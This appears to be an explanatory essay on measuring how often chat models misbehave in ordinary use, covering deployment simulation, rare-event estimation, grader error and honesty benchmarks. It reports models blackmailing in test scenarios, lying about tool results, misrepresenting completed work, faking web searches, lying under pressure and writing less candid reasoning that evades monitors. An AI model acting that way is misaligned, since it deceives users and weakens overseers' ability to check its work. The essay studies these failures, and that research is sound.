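The claim in the 2023 forum post was about "techniques like" RLHF and Constitutional AI. That phrase clearly covers training on conversations that a model has revised to follow written principles, but not reinforcement learning scored by a program. Training on documents and stories before any chat is closer to extra pretraining. If a 2026 Claude model passed the test, that would support a broader claim than the one in the post. If it failed, RLHF and Constitutional AI would have failed even with help from other methods.

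### Separating the training from everything else

Crediting good behaviour to RLHF or Constitutional AI requires comparing models that differ only in that training. The base model shows what pretraining alone produces, and the same model with a careful prompt shows how much instructions can achieve without further training. A helpful-only model, which has had RLHF but no training against harm, helps separate the effects of RLHF itself from the effects of what it rewards. These are compared with the fully trained model, run with and without filters as the test requires. Comparing a 2022 model with a 2026 model can't isolate the effect of the training, because pretraining, prompts and filters have also changed.

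In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and with a supervised model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt only 71% of the time, so a prompt alone closed part of the gap. They preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, which shows the contribution of the reward model and reinforcement learning. The supervised model was the least toxic, so on this evidence reinforcement learning did not reduce toxicity, although the supervised model's replies were also the least popular and may simply have been very short.

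In the 2022 work on Constitutional AI, the helpful-only model became more harmful as its training went on, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. Models that were also trained on harmlessness comparisons, whether from people or from a feedback model, became less harmful under the same kind of reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore moves a model towards whatever the comparisons favour, safe or unsafe, as the formula predicts.

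By 2026 researchers were also using such comparisons to find the cause of a failure. Kutasov and colleagues asked why Claude 4 models would resort to blackmail in the fictional scenarios. Training might have accidentally rewarded something like it, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and never been removed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes putting a smaller model through a reduced version of the safety training. The misbehaviour rate fell only slightly and then levelled off, which points to the second explanation. Two other findings fit that explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were no longer playing the character it had been trained to play. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs before the chat training also reduced the problem, even when the researchers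 changed nothing else.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent, so in agentic settings it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The reward model had a similar gap. When researchers used its scores to select good transcripts for training, the results were worse than when they used a language model with explicit instructions, and they concluded that the reward model was poorly calibrated on how an agent should behave.

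The formula may also explain why the stories helped. If better documents cut a bad reply's starting probability from 10% to 2%, the probability stays at 2% when the reward model doesn't detect the fault. When the score gap is 5 points, the probability falls to about 14 in 100,000, compared with 75 in 100,000 from a 10% start. The effects of improving the starting model and the scoring therefore multiply. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their different kinds of training stacked.

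Anthropic also says that ordinary RLHF on conversations had previously been "sufficient to align" models that people mostly used for chat. This is close to the 2023 claim, and Anthropic has access to far more evidence than a forum poster. But it gave no misbehaviour rate or list of behaviours, and it made the statement in passing, to explain why agents were different.

None of these experiments ran a current model on ordinary conversations with its filters off and measured failure rates in the range of 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. A simple experiment would give the same random sample of real prompts to the base, helpful-only and fully trained versions, and graders would score the answers without knowing which version produced them. The sample would have to be very large because the failures are so rare.

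## How to measure rare failures in real conversations

Developers usually test a new model on a fixed set of prompts. They write some by hand, generate others with a language model, and take the rest from conversations that an earlier model handled badly. These tests can show that a model is capable of failing, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use, because developers chose the prompts for their difficulty.

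A model's rate of unsafe replies on a test can differ greatly from its rate in real traffic. OpenAI's system cards, the reports on tests and risks that it publishes with each release, include a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. GPT-5.4 replied unsafely to 16.9% of the test's prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real traffic, Williams and colleagues found more violations for sexual content (110.2 per 100,000 turns) than for violence (13.7). The test rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts one to the other. On the test's extremism prompts, all four GPT-5-series models had an unsafe rate of 0.0%, yet the rate in real traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

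Hand-written prompts also cover only the faults their writers thought of, and models often recognise them as tests, which may change how they behave. Searching for prompts that break a model can uncover a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't tell us its probability. If a program tries a million strange prompts and one causes a failure, perhaps nobody would ever type that prompt.

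### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tests an unreleased model on prompts from ordinary use, without selecting for hard ones. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with a deployed model. They keep each conversation through the sampled message, delete the rest, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if somebody asked GPT-5.2 to draft a letter and then to shorten it, the simulation keeps both requests and the first draft, and GPT-5.4 writes the shorter version.

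An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. The researchers add any it finds and finalize the grader's instructions for every category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. The developer can use it when deciding whether to release the model, and can publish it in the system card. After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, and the developer reports how close the forecast came. Few safety tests include this last step, which lets the public see whether the forecast was wrong.

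The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they reply. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern disallowed content, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised predictions on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind to the results but not produced entirely before release.

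### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where predicting 10 when the truth is 20 is as large an error as predicting 100 when the truth is 200. But the categories range from under 1 to hundreds of incidents per 100,000 turns, so a method can get a high correlation just by telling common faults from rare ones. The median error is more informative. OpenAI reports it as a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7.

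The simulation was also good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. But 13 cases is a small sample, and three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where its scores of zero gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide, but by less than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

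The simulation did not forecast better than assuming that each fault will be as common as it was in the last release, which takes much less work. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better, but their test did not support this (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, then averaged over the 20 categories, which gives common faults most of the weight. The simulation gained a lot over the simpler method on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 incidents per 100,000, the previous rate was 65 and the actual rate was 207. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127, the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Its worst miss was on calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1, where it forecast 1.7 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

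The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a release changes the model's behaviour a lot, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was a difference between the simulation and production software, which they say they have since fixed. It will take another release to show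 whether the repaired version forecasts better.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an overestimate might delay one that is fit for release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content.

### What the sample leaves out

The sample excludes temporary chats and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, so it may miss many of the most private conversations. People who are ashamed of a problem or frightened by it have a reason to choose those settings. The sample also comes from people who were using the previous model. If a new model can do more, people may ask it for things that no earlier user requested.

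The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders also label only one reply at a time, so they might miss a chatbot that gradually makes somebody dependent on it over two months without writing any reply they would flag.

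A user's reaction can also reveal a fault. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then judge whether the assistant had contributed. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one of them, a user asked in ambiguous terms for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the model wrote one that removed entire rows. The mistake only became clear when the user complained that all the data had gone, and a simulation would have stopped before that point.

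Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of each tool call. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones in pairs, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra materials, the error rate was only 11.6%. The data came from about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff, so it is limited evidence about agents that book travel or pay bills.

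### How many clean turns are enough

Suppose a grader checks n turns and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the turns are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 100,000 turns with no failures, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) expresses the same fact as a 95% chance that a fault at that rate appears at least once in 100,000 turns.

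The table applies the rule to the earlier ceilings for minor, serious and severe failures, and to a rate of 1 in a million. One observed failure raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Rate to rule out | Turns needed with no failures | Turns needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 (minor) | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 (serious) | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
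| 1 per 10 million (severe) | 30 million | 47 million |

Meeting the severe ceiling would take about 23 times as many conversations as Williams and colleagues had from all four models, all without a failure. That sample is large enough only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the required sample doubles. The bound also applies only to the kind of use sampled. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

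Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more than one occurrence, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in roughly 700,000 turns. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to 10 new kinds, so they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. This puts the study's detection threshold at about 2.9 occurrences per 100,000 turns. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

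The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. This rules out everything above the threshold only if the audit never misses a fault that appears 10 times. The only direct evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Comparing two models requires even larger samples. If a sample contains k failures, the standard error of that count is roughly √k. GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about 10 cases in 200,000 turns, give or take 3. GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 26 cases in 700,000 turns, give or take 5. The difference between the two rates is well within what chance could produce.

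### Reaching rarer failures

When a failure is much rarer than 1 in n, a random sample of n will almost always contain none, so it usually can't show how low the true rate is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied other ways to estimate such rates. One is importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution where the failure is common, then gives each observation less weight to correct for the change. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the failure rate from that distribution's tail, without needing to observe any failures.

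The researchers tested both approaches on outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each approach was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and the researchers checked its estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. Both gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the models had at most four layers, and the inputs were artificial sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The "failure" was also one particular next token, while a real failure such as bad medical advice can't be defined so simply.

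Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They changed a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a bad reply half the time, and each bad reply is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model would contain about 250 bad ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably contain none.

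The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in reply to innocent questions, which is closer to ordinary use. However, Angell and colleagues used only 20 leading questions for each trait and tested only two small open models. They note that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing either fault. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

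Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to get round any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. That request was harmful, but if innocent questions are even partly as sensitive to wording, testing one phrasing of each will miss many failures.

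Extrapolation can estimate the risk of rare failures even when the sample contains none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each test query would produce a bad reply. They found that −log(−log p) for the riskiest query rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the 10 riskiest queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of 10 of the true value.

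A forecast with an error of that size would be useful for planning, but the error is at least as large as the gap between the minor and serious ceilings. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and they checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Most of their experiments concerned people seeking instructions for chemical or biological weapons. The non-adversarial experiments used invented system prompts and multiple-choice questions.

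*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event using only a model's replies. The method breaks the event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a reply above some level of severity, and 1 in 10 of those exceeds the next level, then six such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in a million. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

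None of these methods has yet produced a rate for severe failures in real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. That should work well for recognisable risks, such as conversations about suicide. It would help much less with a fatal error in the answer to a routine question, because that conversation would look safe, and the 3/n rule still applies to conversations that look safe.

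### Separating good-faith users from the rest

The rate of bad replies over all traffic can be much higher than the rate for good-faith users. Suppose a model produces 40 bad replies per 100,000 turns, users are trying to get the bad output in 1% of turns, and those turns account for 90% of the bad replies. Then 36 of the 40 come from 1,000 turns, a rate of 3.6%. The other four come from 99,000 turns, a rate of about 4 per 100,000, which would be below the ceiling for minor failures but above the one for serious failures.

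How much the overall failure rate differs from the rate for good-faith users depends on the category. Williams and colleagues define two of their categories, violent and non-violent wrongdoing, as complying with a request about harmful or illegal conduct, so most of those cases probably involve a user who asked for that help. Hardly anyone asks a model to lie about having used a tool or to pretend that it is working in the background, so the two rates should be close for those faults. Emotional reliance is harder to classify, since a lonely person may invite it in good faith.

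OpenAI distinguishes misuse by people from misbehaviour by its models. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a user's increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user meant to deceive that person, OpenAI would treat the case as misuse. But someone in financial trouble might send the same messages, and the conversation alone may not show which the user intended.

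Labelling users' intentions therefore introduces its own errors. In the hypothetical above, if the grader mistakes a tenth of the people seeking bad output for good-faith users, about 3.6 of their 36 bad replies move into the good-faith group. This almost doubles the measured rate for that group, from 4 to 7.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues published no breakdown by intention, so we cannot make this correction from their figures.

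### When the grader is wrong

When a fault is rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the true rate of a fault is 1 per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 good reply in 10,000. It will flag about 11 replies per 100,000, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI found false alarms of this kind when testing GPT-5.5. The model scored low on hateful content because of requests to translate text containing it, which OpenAI's policies allow.

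False alarms are fairly easy to correct, because people can read the few replies that the grader flags. Missed failures are much harder to find. If a reviewer reads 3,000 unflagged replies and finds no failures, then by the 3/n rule the failure rate among unflagged replies could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000. A better approach is to give the grader examples of known failures and count how many it catches. Sheahan did something close to this, using a set with extra problem cases, and found that newer models caught more of them and judged their severity more accurately. However, a set of known failures can't include kinds that nobody has recognised.

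A grader can also miss failures when it applies a narrow definition perfectly. Williams and colleagues count a fabricated fact only when the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue, so an invented reference would not count if the reasoning gave no sign that it was false.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI holds the conversations, chose the sample, ran the graders and counted the outcomes. It registered its predictions publicly, which made them harder to change later, but outsiders still cannot check the counts. During the analysis, Williams and colleagues found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when the correct figure was 267.7. They disclosed and corrected the mistake, which had favoured their method, but nobody outside the company could have caught it.

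WildChat is a partial substitute for private data. It contains about one million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. When Sheahan and Carroll re-ran a sample of these conversations with OpenAI's models, the failure rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real traffic, and about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In a comparison limited to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

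That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two or three years old and about two-thirds of them contain no more than two user messages. But in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. These categories include fabricated facts, lying about tools, concealing uncertainty and misrepresenting completed work. The public data is therefore least reliable for measuring honesty, where a user acting in good faith most needs an independent check.

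Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made the error for concealed uncertainty about three times as large. Even with WildChat, these accuracy checks depended on OpenAI's private figures, and no other company's models have been validated this way.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four developers, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

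Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards good or bad conduct that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as hallucination and excessive compliance, in which case both methods measure the same everyday quality and neither ranking reveals much about rare, serious failures. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for each type of scenario would help to decide between them.

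The rankings may also agree partly because newer models tend to do better on both tests, which could happen even if the tests measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. The judge is an OpenAI model and may favour others trained under the same policies. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

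## Lies and invented facts in ordinary answers

The four most common kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.4's real conversations were all failures of honesty. Together they may affect about one reply in 100. How much this counts against the 2023 claim depends partly on whether the model was mistaken, making something up or lying, and each requires different evidence.

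### Error, fabrication, concealed doubt and lie

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in autumn, so all three answers were wrong. The disagreement among them is evidence that the model had no settled answer and fabricated one each time. The answers also gave no sign of this uncertainty, even though the instruction allowed the model to say that it didn't know.

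The answers are harder to call lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending the receiver to take it as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a neutral question, when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to repeated and related questions agree. DeepSeek-V3 apparently had no such belief about Kalai's birthday. One could still argue that by answering at all it falsely implied that it knew, but that would be a lie about its own knowledge, which is harder to check than a date.

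*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which a model's "default belief" is the stance the ordinary assistant takes in five out of five answers. The study drops every question on which that stance is wrong, so it covers only lies about things the model gets right. This excludes lies that are true by accident, such as when a model wrongly believes a bridge is closed but says under pressure that it is open.

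| Kind of failure | What the model does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error | States something false | A reliable outside source |
| Fabrication | States an invented detail as fact | An outside source, and a sign that the detail has no basis, such as an answer that changes with each asking |
| Concealed doubt | Presents a shaky answer, true or false, as certain | A measure of the model's confidence, or its written reasoning |
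| Lie | Contradicts its own belief to somebody who will take the statement as true | A belief established separately, without pressure |

### Whether the model has to know better

In the forum thread *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?*, RicG counted invented facts against the claim that it is, because they mislead the user whether or not the model had the right answer. Another commenter replied that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Robert_AIZI would have trusted a chatbot of the time to be friendly and helpful with their grandmother, but thought she might "learn" things from it that weren't true. The distinction between lies and mistakes matters more to the developer than to the user, because a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one needs different incentives, while one that lacks the answer needs to look it up or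 say that it doesn't have it.

RicG believed that GPT-4 often knew when its answers were false. In one of RicG's examples, the model claims to have no idea what something is, then writes four paragraphs about it when the user insists. It might have known the answer all along, or it might have made the paragraphs up. RicG suggested bad luck as a third explanation. A model writes one fragment of text at a time, so if it happens to pick a wrong one, it may continue in a way that fits the mistake.

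Asking the same question several times in fresh conversations helps to separate these explanations. If the model has learned the answer, it should give it consistently when nothing discourages it from doing so. If it is making the answer up, its answers should vary widely. If the error was bad luck, most of the answers should be right.

### Lying under pressure

MASK combines repeated questioning with pressure to deceive. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. Separately, they give the model a human-written prompt that creates a reason to say something false. Another model then identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. A vague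 reply such as "some people say" counts as evasion. On 150 examples that people also labelled, the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten leading models for which they list figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. When they then asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answer matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. In 2023, the commenter who disagreed with RicG knew of no evidence that models withheld things they knew. By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that they did, at least when someone gave them a reason to.

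For the 2023 claim, it matters who pressures the model. Scale AI's *MASK* (2025) is a public ranking that uses 500 private examples. In 12.4% of them, somebody asks outright for disinformation, and in another 20.6% the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Neither is good-faith use in the relevant sense. In 27%, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The user may be acting in good faith, but the company that wrote the prompt is not, so a lie there is as much evidence about the company as about the training. The 11% that test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told are the closest to ordinary conversation. The people who wrote the prompts also tested them on seven existing models while looking for prompts that worked. The results are good evidence that models will lie and that some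 lie more than others, but they can't show how often models lie in ordinary use.

Training seems to make a large difference to how honest models are. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which about 83% of the models gave way under pressure. Honesty varied a lot between model families even when size and accuracy were similar, which points to choices made in training. On Scale AI's ranking of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on avoided lying in 95.3% of examples, against 44.5% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an undated rerun, added seven newer models. Most of them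 were no more honest than the old trend predicted, but two were far more honest and were also among the most accurate.

However, a model can score high on MASK and still fabricate answers. The score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no stable belief. Scale AI puts these cases at roughly 25–35% of examples. If a model invented a different birthday every time, it would have no belief to contradict, so MASK would never count its answers as lies.

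An incentive can also push a model toward falsehood when nobody asks for one. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models played an adviser who sees a number and reports it to a listener who will act on it. The adviser's interests differ from the listener's by a fixed amount, b. In the standard economic model of this situation, the adviser is vague and names only a range. By default, the language models instead reported the true number plus b. The paper calls this strategy fully revealing because a listener who has learned to expect it can subtract b and recover the true number. A listener who takes the report at face value, as most people who ask a chatbot for advice do, is wrong by b every time. The stronger models could work out the vague strategy when told how many ranges to use, but it usually left the adviser worse off. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do if vagueness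 helped the adviser.

### Dishonesty in GPT-5.4's real conversations

The production rates come from replies to ordinary ChatGPT users, graded after release as part of the deployment simulation study. The table lists the four most common categories and what the grader had to look for in each.

| OpenAI's label | Per 100,000 turns | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 322.3 | Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not |
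| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 259.1 | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 246.8 | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete |
| Lying About Tools | 206.8 | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents results and attributes them to a tool |

The rates add up to 1,035 per 100,000 turns, or about 1 turn in 97, if no turn falls into more than one category. Some turns probably do, because a model that invents a search result may also present it as certain. If the categories overlapped completely, the combined rate would be that of the largest category, about 1 turn in 310. Someone who gets 10 replies a day would therefore see between 12 and 38 of these failures a year on average, depending on the overlap.

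For these categories the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, saw both the model's reply and the reasoning the model had written before it. The name "Fabricated Facts" is misleading because the reasoning has to contradict the statement, which makes most of these cases closer to lies than to the innocent confusion that RicG's opponent had in mind. On these figures, the 2023 claim fails even under the stricter definition of lying that was meant to defend it. Fabrication in the broader sense must be more common still.

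Even the lowest possible combined rate is 32 times the ceiling of 10 per 100,000 for minor failures. A sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 2,250 cases of fabricated facts, so chance can't explain the excess. False alarms and bad-faith requests would have to account for 97% of those cases to bring the rate down to the ceiling. If only 1 in 300 of the fabricated facts harmed somebody's finances, health or work, the rate of serious failures would exceed its ceiling too. The test doesn't require a model to do better than competent professionals, and Williams and colleagues didn't compare the two. Professionals bluff too, but they seem unlikely to knowingly state a falsehood as often as once in 310 answers.

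Less often, GPT-5.4 also claimed first-hand experience of the physical world, such as having possessions or contacts (34.5 turns per 100,000), or told users that it was working in the background when it was not (8.3 per 100,000).

Sheahan describes how two users experienced such failures without trying to provoke them. One had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently named a different, weaker earthquake from an out-of-date source, and when the user questioned this, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. The first answer may have been an honest error, but the later ones expressed no doubt even though the user had given good reason for it. The other user waited for hours while ChatGPT promised delivery times and reported progress on work, before it admitted that it could not do the work.

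A grader that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being candid. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and Astra behaved better overall in the company's alignment tests. But if such a grader finds a lower rate of fabricated facts in a model like this, the model may be lying less, or its reasoning may be less candid. Checking a sample of answers against outside sources would help show which.

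### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to both stages of training. Their argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a pile that is half true statements and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

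rate of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the pile it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid replies, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is around the cut-off. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is only about 0.005. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model misjudges whether a reply is valid 10% of the time, it will therefore write errors nearly 20% of the time or more.

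Models have trouble telling correct birthdays from incorrect ones because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts like these, the researchers show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday because it appears so often. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

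A finished assistant could still avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. Further training could move a language model in that direction. Several studies they cite found that RLHF and related methods reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a rater is likely to recognise.

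"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes invented answers about obscure facts to the way the field scores its tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess at 20% confidence is worth 0.2 on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and the model does better to say "I don't know". The table gives the average value of an answer under four penalties, with "I don't know" always worth 0.

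| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 | Lose 3 | Lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Many existing tests could adopt this scoring without new questions.

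The effect on training can be large. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to guess or to admit ignorance, and β, which sets how strongly the reward counts, is 0.1. At the optimum of RLHF, a reward of 0.2 for guessing multiplies the odds of a guess by e^2, about 7.4, and raises its probability to 88%. With the 3-point penalty, the probability falls to about 3 in 10 billion.

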